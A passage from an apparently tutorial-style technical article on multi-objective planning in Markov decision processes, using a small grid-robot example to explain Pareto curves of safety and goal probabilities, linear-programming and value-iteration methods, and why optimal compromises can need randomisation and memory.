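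On the 7×7 grid described earlier, the best policy for this formula accepts a higher average risk to avoid very risky positions. On a second grid, which measures 9×10 and has a hole in its central wall, the best policy follows the right side of the wall, in the sixth column, and steers the robot back towards that column whenever it slips away. If the robot has slipped too far left and the wall blocks its way back, the policy follows the left side of the wall, in the fourth column.

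For each grid, the algorithm produces a curve that pairs the achievable values of p with a second probability, which it uses only internally. On the 9×10 grid this curve is not convex, so a point on the line between two achievable points may not be achievable. Ohlmann and colleagues therefore leave the points unconnected. Choosing randomly between two policies no longer guarantees that every point on such a line can be achieved, because a state either meets the inner threshold or does not.

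The 3×2 grid shows the same effect if the inner threshold is 0.8 and applies to the policy in use. A policy that is safe with probability exactly 0.8 whenever the robot is in s0 satisfies the nested formula with probability 0.8 and reaches the goal with probability 0.189. The east policy satisfies the formula with probability 0 and reaches the goal with probability 0.5. No policy achieves the midpoint of these two pairs, (0.4, 0.344), because a goal probability above 0.189 requires a safety probability below 0.8. The starting state then fails the inner requirement, so the nested probability is 0.

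## How are the possible combinations of safety and goal probability computed?

To answer queries with separate thresholds, a planner must find which pairs of thresholds a single policy can meet. For the grid, we can solve a small linear program by hand, which gives the value of 41/180 quoted earlier. For large models, a search based on value iteration is usually much faster than linear programming.

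### The achievable set and the Pareto curve

The achievable set contains all pairs (x, y) for which some policy has a safety probability of at least x and a goal probability of at least y. Lowering x or y therefore gives another achievable pair. The Pareto curve consists of the achievable pairs in which neither value can be raised without lowering the other.

An agent can choose randomly between two policies before its first move, so the set of achievable combinations is convex, which means it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If the agent follows policy A with probability λ and policy B otherwise, its safety probability is λ times A's plus (1 − λ) times B's, and its goal probability is calculated the same way.

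The set also has only finitely many corners, and a deterministic policy achieves each of them. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a researcher who wants a lot of recognition for little effort. Three plans achieve the corners of the curve: not writing a paper, writing one and posting it online, and writing one and submitting it to a conference until the conference accepts it. Mixtures of these plans achieve every other point on the curve.

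On the grid, the robot can choose between two actions in each of s0, s1, s4 and s5, so it has 16 memoryless deterministic policies. They produce only five different pairs of probabilities for G ¬hazard and GF goal1: (0.9, 0.15), (0.9, 0.1), (0.9, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, 0). The achievable set is the four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (0.9, 0), (0.9, 0.15) and (0, 0.5). Its Pareto curve is the line segment between the south policy's pair and the east policy's pair.

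Larger models have too many policies to list. With two actions in each of 40 states, there are about a trillion memoryless deterministic policies, and some corners may require policies with memory.

The two ends of the grid's curve come from policies that differ only in s0. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove more generally that, for long-run average costs, neighbouring corners of the Pareto front correspond to deterministic policies that differ in exactly one state. An algorithm can therefore move along the front's edges by changing one action at a time. Their proof assumes that, under any given memoryless policy, the system settles into the same long-run behaviour wherever it starts. The grid does not meet this condition, because a robot can end up in either of two traps.

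### From formulas to targets

Etessami and colleagues compute the achievable set by turning each formula into a set of targets the agent must reach. We follow the version described by Kwiatkowska and Parker, which uses deterministic Rabin automata.

Each formula is translated into an automaton, which reads the labels along a run one by one and changes state in response. If the automaton is deterministic, the labels read so far determine its current state, so the agent can track that state while choosing actions. A Rabin automaton accepts or rejects a run based on which states the automaton visits infinitely often.

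The automaton for G ¬hazard has two states, "clear" and "entered". It starts in "clear", moves to "entered" when it reads a hazard label, and stays there. It accepts a run if it never leaves "clear". The automaton for GF goal1 also has two states, which record whether the latest label was goal1. It accepts a run if it reads goal1 infinitely often.

Each state of the product MDP combines a state of the original MDP with a state of each automaton. The actions and their probabilities stay the same. On the grid, only the automaton for G ¬hazard adds states, as in the computation for the joint requirement. The automaton for GF goal1 adds none because the robot's position already shows whether it is at goal1. We write h1 to h5 for positions s1 to s5 once the robot has been in the hazard. The product has ten reachable states: s0, s2, s3, s4, s5 and h1 to h5.

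The method first finds the end components. An end component is a set of states, with chosen actions, in which the agent can stay forever and keep visiting every state in the set. Under any policy, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1, so it is enough to check which formulas hold for a run that settles in each one.

| End component | Actions | Avoids the hazard? | Keeps returning to goal1? |
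|---|---|---|---|
| {s2} or {s3} | stuck | yes | no |
| {s4, s5} | east, west | yes | yes |
| {h4, h5} | east, west | no | yes |
| {h2} or {h3} | stuck | no | no |

State s0 is not an end component, because both of its actions can take the robot out of it.

The planner replaces the end components with targets. It adds one sink, a state that the agent never leaves, for each combination of formulas that can hold together. The three sinks here are "safe only", "goal only" and "both". The robot can move to "safe only" from s2 and s3, to "both" from s4 and s5, and to "goal only" from h4 and h5. Moving to a sink represents staying in the end component forever.

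The safety probability is now the probability of reaching "safe only" or "both", and the goal probability is the probability of reaching "goal only" or "both". For the south policy, these probabilities are 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, as before.

### The linear program

A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. In the program of Etessami and colleagues, the variable y(v, a) is the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state v. These numbers have to balance: the agent leaves a state as often as it arrives there, if we count the start as an arrival. For every state v that is not a sink,

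Σ y(v, a) = start(v) + Σ δ(u, a)(v) · y(u, a),

where the left-hand sum runs over the actions in v and the right-hand sum over all states u and their actions. The value start(v) is 1 for the initial state and 0 for the others. For a sink t, the variable y(t) equals the expected number of arrivals. Since the agent arrives there at most once, y(t) is also the probability of reaching t.

Before writing these equations, the planner has to remove every state from which no sink is reachable. For example, the only action in state h2 leads back to h2. If h2 were kept, its equation would be y = arrivals + y, which holds only if the robot never arrives there. The program would then exclude the south policy, which ends in h2 with probability 0.05. Removing h2 and dropping the probability of entering it from the program avoids this. Earlier work by Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger on discounted rewards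 did not need this step, because later visits count for less and the totals are always finite.

On the grid, only the choice in s0 involves a trade-off. We can therefore fix the other actions as in the south and east policies and write y_e and y_s for the expected uses of east and south in s0. An attempt to go east returns the robot to s0 with probability 0.4, so the balance equation is y_e + y_s = 1 + 0.4·y_e, or

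0.6·y_e + y_s = 1.

The robot arrives in s3 with probability 0.8·y_s and in s4, without having been in the hazard, with probability 0.1·y_s. It arrives in the hazard with probability 0.6·y_e + 0.1·y_s and reaches h4 from there half the time. This gives

- safety = 0.8·y_s + 0.1·y_s = 0.9·y_s
- goal = 0.1·y_s + 0.5·(0.6·y_e + 0.1·y_s) = 0.3·y_e + 0.15·y_s.

Suppose that the safety probability must be at least 0.7. Then y_s must be at least 7/9. Using the balance equation to eliminate y_e gives a goal probability of 0.5 − 0.35·y_s, which is highest when y_s is smallest. The solution is therefore y_s = 7/9 and y_e = 10/27, with a goal probability of 0.5 − 0.35 × 7/9 = 41/180 ≈ 0.228. Dividing y_e by y_e + y_s gives 10/31 ≈ 0.32, the probability with which the robot should choose east whenever it is in s0.

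The same equations describe the whole curve. Substituting y_s = safety/0.9 gives

goal = 0.5 − (7/18) · safety, for safety between 0 and 0.9.

The slope of −7/18 means that lowering the safety probability by 0.1 raises the goal probability by about 0.039, as found earlier. With the transition probabilities from PRISM's tutorial, the coefficient 0.15 becomes 0.45 and the slope becomes −1/18, so the same reduction raises the goal probability by less than 0.006.

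If no policy can meet the thresholds, the program has no solution. A safety probability of 0.95, for example, would require y_s to be about 1.06, but the balance equation limits it to 1. For a strict bound, such as a goal probability above 41/180, Etessami and colleagues add a variable z for the amount by which the solution exceeds the bound, and maximize z. If the safety threshold is 0.7, the maximum is 0, so no policy meets the strict bound.

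The program considers only policies that are memoryless on the product, but no other policy can do better. Suppose some policy achieved a pair outside the region described by the program. Because the region is convex, some non-negative weights for safety and the goal would give this pair a higher weighted sum than every pair in the region. But maximizing a weighted sum of the probabilities of reaching sinks is a single-objective problem, which some memoryless policy always solves. That policy's pair lies in the region, so the pair outside cannot have a higher weighted sum.

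### Searching with weighted sums

The proof also suggests another way to compute the curve. Etessami and colleagues noted in 2008 that a planner could approximate it with any routine that maximizes weighted sums, including value iteration. Forejt and colleagues turned this into a practical algorithm, in which the weights only guide the search and need not express anyone's preferences.

For given weights, value iteration on the product finds a policy that maximizes the weighted sum of the two probabilities. The algorithm then computes each probability separately under this policy. The resulting pair and all its mixtures with pairs found earlier are achievable, which gives an approximation of the achievable set from inside. Pairs with a higher weighted sum are unachievable, which gives an approximation from outside. The algorithm chooses new weights where the two approximations are far apart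 and stops when the gap is small enough.

On the grid, three rounds are enough:

| Weights (safety, goal) | Highest weighted sum | Pair found | New limit on all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | (0.9, 0.15) | safety ≤ 0.9 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | goal ≤ 0.5 |
| (0.28, 0.72) | 0.36 | (0.9, 0.15) or (0, 0.5) | 0.28·safety + 0.72·goal ≤ 0.36 |

After two rounds, the inner approximation extends to the line between the two pairs, while the outer one still includes the point (0.9, 0.5). The third round uses the weights that give both known pairs the same weighted sum, 0.36. If a better pair existed beyond the line, this round would find one. We can check that there is none by working backwards through the product. Reaching "safe only" is worth 0.28, "goal only" 0.72 and "both" 1, so the hazard is worth 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36. Going south from s0 is worth 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 ×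 0.36 = 0.36. Going east until the robot enters the hazard is also worth 0.36. The third limit therefore coincides with the line, and the curve is exact.

The first row depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. With a weight of 0 on the goal, a policy that goes south and then never reaches goal1 is as good as the south policy, so the first pair could be (0.9, 0). In that case, the algorithm would find (0.9, 0.15) in the third round, with weights of 5/14 and 9/14, and complete the curve in a fourth round, with weights of 0.28 and 0.72.

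A planner with specific thresholds can often stop sooner. The thresholds (0.7, 0.2) lie inside the inner approximation after two rounds, so they are achievable. The thresholds (0.7, 0.25) are still outside it at that point, and the third round rules them out. Their weighted sum is 0.28 × 0.7 + 0.72 × 0.25 = 0.376, which is more than any policy can achieve.

The error in value iteration can make the outer approximation exclude combinations that a policy achieves. If the planner treated the lower bound after six rounds, 0.4898, as the highest goal probability any policy can reach, it would wrongly reject a goal threshold of 0.495, which the east policy meets. Quatmann and Katoen (2020), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards*, avoid this by placing the outer line at an upper bound for the best weighted sum and the inner point at the values of an actual policy.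 On the grid, the upper bound after six rounds is 0.5051, so 0.495 remains possible. They also extend the search to objectives such as average energy use over unlimited time.

### Running times

Forejt and colleagues compared their search with an existing implementation of linear programming on a 2.66 GHz computer with 8 GB of memory. The table shows some of their results for two objectives. The third and fourth columns give the time taken to find the best value for one objective under a limit on the other, and the last column gives the time the search took for the whole curve.

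| Model | States | Linear program | Weighted search | Whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol | 61,017 | 144 s | 0.87 s | 1.06 s |
| Consensus protocol | 181,129 | out of memory | 2.83 s | 3.44 s |
| Team formation | 96,665 | 11.6 s | 1.08 s | 1.72 s |
| Team formation | 907,993 | out of memory | 5.66 s | 12.7 s |
| Task scheduler | 31,965 | 59.2 s | 6.10 s | 8.08 s |
| Task scheduler | 2,457,510 | out of memory | 3,939 s | 5,362 s |

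Wherever both methods finished, the search was faster, from about 3 times faster on one network protocol to more than 150 times faster on the consensus protocol. One reason is that the curves were simple, so with two objectives the algorithm needed only 2 to 11 points for the whole curve. Adding a third objective raised the number of points to about 60 and the time for the largest team formation model from 13 to 142 seconds.

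The search can also handle deadlines. A linear program would need a separate copy of each state for every number of remaining steps. For a power controller with 636 states and a deadline of 300 steps, that means about 190,000 copies. Value iteration instead works backwards for 300 rounds, and the algorithm computed the controller's curve in 0.36 seconds.

### How hard is it to compute the curve?

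Checking one pair of thresholds takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP, because the linear program has about one variable per state and action of the product, and linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. The time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of an LTL formula, but that is also true when there is only one formula. In practice, the formulas are usually short and the MDP is large.

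Writing down the exact curve can be much harder. Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs with n states whose curves have at least n^(c·log n) corners, for some constant c > 0. This number grows faster than any polynomial in n, even though the MDPs have only two targets, one red and one blue.

The construction starts from a route-planning problem in which every road has two costs, such as time and money. Mathematicians already knew of networks for this problem with that many corners. Each road becomes an action that moves the agent along the road with probability 1/2, or sends it to the red or blue target with a small probability. A lower first cost makes the red target more likely, and a lower second cost makes the blue target more likely. The agent is half as likely to reach each successive road, so the construction doubles these target probabilities from one road to the next. The total probability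 of reaching the red target is then a constant minus a multiple of the route's first cost, and the same holds for the blue target and the second cost. Every corner of the route-planning problem therefore becomes a corner of the MDP's curve.

The search by Forejt and colleagues has the same problem. Each point it finds lies on a new face of the curve, so it always finishes, but the number of faces can be exponential.

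An approximate curve avoids this difficulty. For a tolerance ε, Etessami and colleagues look for a set of achievable pairs such that, for every achievable pair (x, y), the set contains a pair (x′, y′) with x ≤ (1 + ε)x′ and y ≤ (1 + ε)y′. They prove that a planner can compute such a set in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and in 1/ε. On the grid, 7 pairs are enough for a tolerance of 10%, and 70 for a tolerance of 1%. If the planner also allows mixtures of the listed pairs, the two ends of the line describe the grid's curve exactly. Etessami and colleagues cite later work by Diakonikolas and Yannakakis, who found a polynomial-time algorithm for the smallest approximation of this kind with two objectives.

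### What current tools handle

PRISM can answer `multi` queries with value iteration, which is the default, or linear programming. Its linear programming option cannot handle deadlines or Pareto queries. For multi-objective queries, PRISM computes values only for a single initial state and does not support interval iteration, the two-sided version of value iteration. Without interval iteration, the numerical answers have no guaranteed error bound.

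Storm's documentation page *Properties* describes the same three types of query, with examples that combine F and G. These two operators are enough for the grid, where F goal1 and GF goal1 give the same pairs. In *Verification of multi-objective Markov models*, Quatmann (2023) added methods to Storm that track numerical errors and so produce reliable inner and outer approximations, including for models with millions of states. The methods cover total rewards, long-run averages and limits on accumulated costs. Storm's website lists 1.13.0, from May 2026, as the current version.

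Both tools have to store the model's states, so memory limits the size of the problems they can solve. D'Argenio and colleagues avoid this by drawing deterministic policies at random and simulating them. Each policy is stored as a 32-bit number. In each state, the program hashes this number together with the state to choose the action. The simulations give an estimate and a margin of error for each objective. Taking the pessimistic end of every margin yields an inner approximation that is correct with a chosen level of confidence.

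On the paper's largest artificial model, Storm ran out of memory after 23 minutes, while each fixed-budget experiment finished in 11 seconds. But sampling cannot provide a guaranteed outer approximation in finite time, because it cannot rule out having missed a better policy. On the grid, 1 in 16 memoryless deterministic policies achieves (0.9, 0.15), so random draws would find one quickly. In a model with 40 binary choices, the best policy could be one in a trillion. Different random seeds can also produce noticeably different curves, even on the paper's benchmarks.

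## Why can the best compromise need chance and memory?

In Kwiatkowska and Parker's solution for a required safety probability of 0.7, the robot goes east with probability 0.3226 at each visit to s0 and south otherwise, and it reaches its goal with probability 0.228. Always going south would be safer than required, while always going east would not be safe at all. Choosing at random lets the robot give up the excess safety to raise its chance of reaching the goal.

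### What a 0.7 chance of safety means

Over a whole run, the robot leaves s0 by going south with probability 7/9 and by going east, which always takes it into the hazard, with probability 2/9. In a fleet of 900 robots, about 200 would go east into the hazard, and 100 of them would go on to reach goal1. Of the 700 that went south, 70 would slip into the hazard and 105 would reach goal1. Altogether, 630 robots would stay safe (a probability of 0.7) and 205 would succeed (0.228).

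The guarantee of 70% average safety describes the plan as seen from the start, when every robot faces the same risk of 0.3. Anyone who depends on one of those 200 robots may still object that the plan is not safe at all for them, but the south policy's 0.9 is also an average, over robots that slip into the hazard and robots that don't.

The reply is correct about the probabilities, but a slip differs from a random draw. A robot that has slipped is already in the hazard, while one that has drawn "east" is still in s0 and could go south instead. A supervisor who saw the draw would therefore have to let the robot walk into a danger it could still largely avoid. That may be acceptable if the requirement limits losses across a fleet, but it is harder to defend if each robot carries a passenger.

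### One draw or many

The robot can also draw a policy at random once, before its first move, and follow it for the whole run. Drawing the east policy with probability 2/9 and the south policy with probability 7/9 gives the same pair, (0.7, 0.228). But after a failed attempt to go east, a robot that draws at every visit is back where it began, with a safety probability of 0.7, while one that drew the east policy at the start keeps going east and has a safety probability of 0.

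Main and Randour (2025) prove in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* that one random choice is enough for a large class of objectives, including all probabilities of events. With d objectives, an agent can obtain any combination of values that some policy achieves by randomly choosing one of at most d + 1 deterministic policies at the start and following it throughout. On the grid's Pareto curve, two policies are enough.

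Main and Randour give the example of a commuter who can cycle to work or try to catch a train during a strike. The commuter wants to arrive within 40 time units with a probability above 90%, and to take less than 27 on average. No deterministic policy achieves both, but choosing at random between always waiting for the train and giving up on it after two attempts does. They conclude that, in many settings, randomisation is useful only for balancing objectives.

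A single draw also limits how much of the agent's behaviour is random. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) describes optimal policies for discounted rewards whose number of random choices in any run depends on the number of constraints. A memoryless randomised policy may instead have to draw infinitely often. On the grid the difference is small, because a robot that draws at every visit to s0 makes only 31/27 ≈ 1.15 draws on average.

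### What a planner loses without chance

Some designers want no random choices. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, point out that randomisation makes behaviour harder to reproduce and therefore to debug. They add that it is unpopular in medicine, and that all copies of a product should have the same design.

On the grid, a deterministic robot can vary how many times, k, it tries east before it turns south. If it then follows the south policy, its safety probability is 0.9 · 0.4ᵏ and its goal probability is 0.5 − 0.35 · 0.4ᵏ. This gives (0.9, 0.15) for k = 0, (0.36, 0.36) for k = 1 and (0.144, 0.444) for k = 2. All these pairs lie on the Pareto curve, but none has a safety probability between 0.36 and 0.9. A deterministic robot that needs a safety probability of at least 0.7 must therefore go south at once, which gives it a goal probability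 of 0.15 instead of the 0.228 possible with randomization.

The table shows the best goal probability for several safety requirements.

| Required safety | Deterministic, no memory | Deterministic, counts attempts | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.228 |
| 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.383 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.444 | 0.461 |

Counting can partly replace a random draw because the terrain is random. An attempt to go east fails with probability 0.4, and a robot that remembers the outcome can use it like a coin toss. But the robot can't choose the odds, and each attempt exposes it to the hazard.

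The memory a deterministic policy needs can grow without limit. In an example by Delgrange and colleagues, an agent must reach one target with probability 0.5ᵏ and another target the rest of the time. It can do this with one random choice, or by counting k steps before switching to a different action. No deterministic policy with less memory achieves both probabilities.

### Finding the best deterministic policy

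Ruling out chance also makes planning harder. Delgrange and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a memoryless deterministic policy can meet two given thresholds, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. If the agent may use chance and memory, a polynomial-time algorithm exists for any fixed number of objectives.

The proof starts from the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a given total. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the total is 9. An agent enters one of three rooms at random, with probabilities 3/15, 5/15 and 7/15, and in each room it chooses between a red and a blue exit. It must leave by a red exit with probability at least 9/15 and by a blue exit with probability at least 6/15. A deterministic agent would have to choose red in rooms whose numbers add up to exactly 9, and no combination of rooms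 does. An agent that chooses red with probability 0.6 in every room meets both thresholds without solving the subset sum problem.

For nested requirements, allowing only deterministic, memoryless policies can make planning easier. Ohlmann and colleagues list finding such a policy for a PCTL formula as NP-complete. The problem's complexity is unknown when policies may use both chance and memory.

To find deterministic policies, Delgrange and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A variable for each state and action is 1 if the policy takes that action and 0 otherwise, and exactly one action per state gets a 1. Other variables track the value of each objective in each state. End components, such as a state with an action that leads back to it, require extra constraints. The equation for such a state's value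 can reduce to x = x, which is true for any number, so without these constraints the solver could credit the agent with a success that never happens.

The search for the whole curve also changes, because a point between two achievable pairs may no longer be achievable. The algorithm divides the space of pairs into regions. In each region, it either finds a policy or proves that none exists, then divides what is left.

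Delgrange and colleagues implemented this in Storm and tested it on 13 benchmarks, which often had more than 10^10,000 memoryless deterministic policies. For a rover model with about 20,000 states and two objectives, the program approximated the curve to within 1% of each objective's range in 110 seconds. A job scheduling model with only 117 states but three objectives took 2,042 seconds. To allow limited memory, the planner combines the model with a small memory and runs the same program on the result.

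### Remembering that a hazard has occurred

On the grid, the robot needs no memory if it can choose at random, because nothing it does after leaving s0 affects its safety.

That changes if the robot may meet a second hazard. Suppose it crosses dangerous ground, entering a hazard with probability 1/2, and then reaches a junction. There it can take a careful route, which has no hazards and leads to the goal with probability 1/2, or a bold route, which always passes through a hazard and then reaches the goal.

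| Conduct at the junction | Safety | Goal | Expected number of hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bold only after a hazard | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Bold with probability 0.5, whatever happened before | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Bold only if there was no hazard | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Always bold | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

A robot that has entered a hazard can't make its run safe again, so being bold from then on doesn't reduce its chance of meeting either requirement. If it remembers whether it has entered a hazard, it can raise its goal probability from 0.5 to 0.75 and keep its safety probability at 0.5. Without memory, it can reach a goal probability of 0.75 only by being bold half the time, which halves its safety probability.

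In this case the robot has to remember only one fact, the one the product MDP records by distinguishing "clear" from "entered". With several separate targets or hazards, the agent may have to remember which of them it has already visited. There are 2ⁿ combinations for n of them, and Delgrange and colleagues note that the memory needed can grow exponentially.

Etessami and colleagues show that an agent can need chance and memory even when a query concerns only whether probabilities equal 0 or 1. For example, if an agent has one irreversible choice between two targets, it can have a positive probability of reaching each only by choosing at random.

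### Avoiding hazards or counting them

The policy that takes risks only after the robot has entered a hazard has a drawback. If the safety requirement is never to enter a hazard, the first entry already violates it, and further entries don't change the safety probability. Under this policy, the robot deliberately enters a second hazard. Few designers would want this if the first hazard only scratched the robot and the second could break a wheel.

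They could limit the expected number of hazards instead. Being bold only after a hazard raises this number from 0.5 to 1, so a limit of 0.5 rules it out and the robot must always be careful. With a limit of 0.75, the robot can be bold in a quarter of all runs and achieve its goal with probability 0.625. Memory no longer helps the robot choose these runs, because each bold choice adds one hazard whether or not one occurred earlier.

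But the expected number of hazards doesn't show how they are distributed over the runs. The three policies in the table with a goal probability of 0.75 all have an expected number of 1. Under one, half of the runs have two hazards and half have none, while under another every run has exactly one. A designer who wants as many unharmed robots as possible would prefer the first distribution, but if each hazard causes a similar repair bill, both cost the same.

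The planner can also impose both limits. Kwiatkowska and Parker describe methods that accept expected totals alongside probabilities, and entering a hazard can count as 1 towards such a total. With a safety probability of at least 0.5 and at most 0.75 expected hazards, the robot can be bold in half of the runs in which it has already entered a hazard and careful in all other runs. This gives a goal probability of 0.625. The two measures agree on the 3×2 grid because the robot can enter the hazard at most once, so the expected number of hazards is 1 minus the safety probability.

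### Keeping to the plan or planning afresh

Planning again at the junction can violate the original safety requirement, even though the robot knows more there than it did at the start. Suppose the robot originally required a safety probability of at least 0.5 and now applies the same threshold to the rest of the run. It can then be bold with probability 0.5, whatever happened before, so a robot that has already been lucky uses the same allowance for risk twice. Measured from the start, this gives (0.25, 0.75), which violates the original requirement and has the same goal probability as the original plan, (0.5, 0.75).

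Replanning can also undo a random choice, so the compromise works only if the robot acts on the result of its draw. If a robot in s0 draws "east" and then reconsiders before moving, it faces the same problem it had before the draw. A robot that draws again whenever it gets "east" always ends up going south, and its goal probability falls to 0.15.

Bellman's principle states that, for a single objective without constraints, an optimal plan remains optimal from every state the agent can reach. Haviv (1996) showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* that the principle can fail when a plan must keep an expected value within a limit.

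*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) explains Haviv's example. The agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states on average. With probability 0.5, it ends up in a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it chooses between earning $10 and $20 per step, and if it takes $20, it spends 10% of its time in bad states. Taking $20 would bring the average over both cases to 15%, so the agent has to take $10. An agent that started at the point of choice could take $20, because 10% is within the limit.

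Haviv finds this unreasonable, since an agent that has reached the choice knows it will never enter the other region. Chong and colleagues reply that the original plan is still optimal if the limit changes along the way. The bad region's 20% uses up part of the allowance, so the limit at the point of choice falls to 5%, which keeps the average of the two at 12.5%.

They concede that such adjusted limits can be absurd. In another of their examples, a person who may win the lottery wants to be broke for at most 30% of the time in expectation. If they don't win, they can't afford a yacht. If the probability of winning is below 1/11, then under the optimal plan a winner squanders the money, because winning is so rare that a winner's choices have little effect on the average.

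Limits on variance can also lead to strange behavior. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example in which an agent first incurs a cost of 0 or 10, each with probability 0.5. It can then incur a further 10 in either case, for a total of 10 or 20 with a variance of 25. If the variance limit is below 25, the best available plan is to incur a further 20 after a first cost of 0 and a further 10 after a first cost of 10. The agent deliberately wastes 10 after a lucky start so that the total is always 20.

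Haviv proposes imposing the limit on every run, with probability 1, instead of on the average. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, had already compared the two types of limit and found them equivalent for some classes of MDP, but in many others they lead to different policies. A limit on every run stops the lottery winner from squandering the money. In Haviv's example, however, no policy can meet it, because half of all runs end in the region with 20% bad states. For hazard avoidance, such a limit would require a safety probability of 1, which the robot can't achieve from s0.

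Chong and colleagues therefore suggest limiting only what the agent's decisions can still affect. In Haviv's example, the limit would apply to the two incomes but not to the region that the agent can't avoid, so the agent could take $20. At the junction, the robot would have to limit the risk of further hazards even after a first one. This gives the robot a reason to be careful again, but the limits no longer guarantee anything about the average over all runs.

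Chow and Pavone keep the original limit and treat the remaining allowance for risk as part of the state. On the grid, a required safety probability of 0.7 leaves an allowance of 0.3. Trying east even once carries a risk of at least 0.6, so a deterministic robot has to go south and leaves 0.2 of its allowance unused. A single random draw divides the allowance unequally. The robot draws the east policy with probability 2/9 and gets an allowance of 1, or draws the south policy with probability 7/9 and gets 0.1. The average allowance is 2/9 × 1 + 7/9 × 0.1 = 0.3.

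At the junction, a robot that started with an allowance of 0.5 has an allowance of 1 if it has already entered a hazard and 0 if it hasn't. If it plans again with these values, it arrives at its original plan, so the plan is now consistent over time. But the robot still takes risks after a hazard. If the designer wants it to be careful then, the requirement has to say so, for example by limiting the number of hazards.

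## When do safety and the goal exclude each other?

Even a policy that uses randomization and memory cannot meet some requirements. People may then call safety and the goal mutually exclusive, which can mean that no single run achieves both, that a plan without any risk never reaches the goal, that the thresholds for safety and for reaching the goal are too high to meet together, or that the agent has to face the same danger forever. These problems need different tests, and a model can have one of them without the others.

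### No run achieves both

If every path to the goal passes through a hazard state, no run can be both safe and successful. We can test for this by deleting the hazard states and checking whether the agent can still reach the goal. The result depends only on which moves are possible, not on their exact probabilities.

On the 3×2 grid, deleting s1 leaves the path s0, s4, s5, so some runs achieve both safety and the goal. Kwiatkowska and Parker found that the highest probability of achieving both is 0.1. We can block this path by making the 0.1 slip from s0 lead to s3 instead of s4. Without s1, the robot can then reach only s3 from s0, and it gets stuck there. The south policy now gives (0.9, 0.05), because the robot reaches goal1 only after slipping into the hazard, and the east policy still gives (0, 0.5).

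No run can now both reach the goal and stay safe, so a joint requirement is impossible at any positive threshold. Separate requirements can still be met. For example, the robot can achieve (0.7, 0.15) by choosing randomly between the two policies.

Two requirements can also contradict each other whatever the map. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent can spend the rest of a run in two states, s1 and s2. The agent can keep returning to s1 forever with probability 1, or eventually leave s1 for good with probability 1, but no run can do both.

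### Certain safety rules out the goal

If the agent must stay safe with probability 1, it can't take any action that might lead into the hazard, however small the risk. Deleting the hazard states is then not enough. The planner also has to delete actions:

1. Delete all hazard states.
2. Delete every action that has a positive probability of leading to a deleted state.
3. Delete every state that has no actions left.
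4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The remaining states form the certainly safe region. In each of them, the agent has an action that keeps it in the region, so it can stay safe forever. From a deleted state, every policy has a positive probability of entering the hazard, because each action may lead to a state that the procedure deleted earlier.

On the grid, the procedure first deletes s1. Both actions in s0 can lead to s1, so it deletes them next, and then s0, which has no actions left. States s2 to s5 remain with all their actions. A robot in s0 therefore has no plan that is certain to be safe, whether or not it has a goal. A robot in s4 has one that also reaches goal1 with probability 1.

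If we add the action "stay" to s0, that state remains in the region, but "stay" is the only action left there. The robot can then be certain of its safety only if it gives up the goal. Safety and the goal no longer exclude each other once the planner accepts even a small risk. If the required safety probability is 0.99, the robot can follow the south policy with probability 0.1 and otherwise stay, so that it reaches the goal with probability 0.015.

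Etessami and colleagues use a similar procedure when the query is only whether probabilities are 1 or greater than 0. If safety and the goal must both be certain, the planner also deletes every state from which no safe and successful run is possible. On the grid, this removes the traps s2 and s3. The robot then can't go west from s4 or north from s5, because those actions may lead into a trap. Only the loop between s4 and s5 remains, so s4 and s5 are the only states from which both requirements can hold with probability 1.

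An agent can be outside the certainly safe region before it violates any limit. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 20 metres ahead, no action can prevent a collision. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) distinguishes the safe set, the states in which the agent violates no limit now, from a policy's feasible set, the states from which the agent will never violate one under that policy.

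*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as feasible if some policy can keep it safe forever. A state can be feasible in this sense without being in the feasible set of a particular policy. On the grid with "stay", for example, s0 is feasible, but it isn't in the feasible set of the south policy.

Inside the feasible region, an agent may have to give up very little to stay safe. Zhang and colleagues trained a controller for a humanoid robot that has to walk without touching a protected area. In simulation, the robot stayed safe in 99.95% of cases and kept 97% of the reward it would have earned without the safety mechanism. A strong push can take the robot outside the feasible region, where the controller tries to limit the worst harm. In one demonstration, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from a person.

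### The thresholds are too high together

The weighted search ruled out the thresholds (0.7, 0.25) on the original grid, although each is possible alone. The grid's linear program gives a direct proof. With y_e and y_s again standing for the expected uses of east and south in s0, the requirements are

- safety: 0.9·y_s ≥ 0.7
- goal: 0.3·y_e + 0.15·y_s ≥ 0.25.

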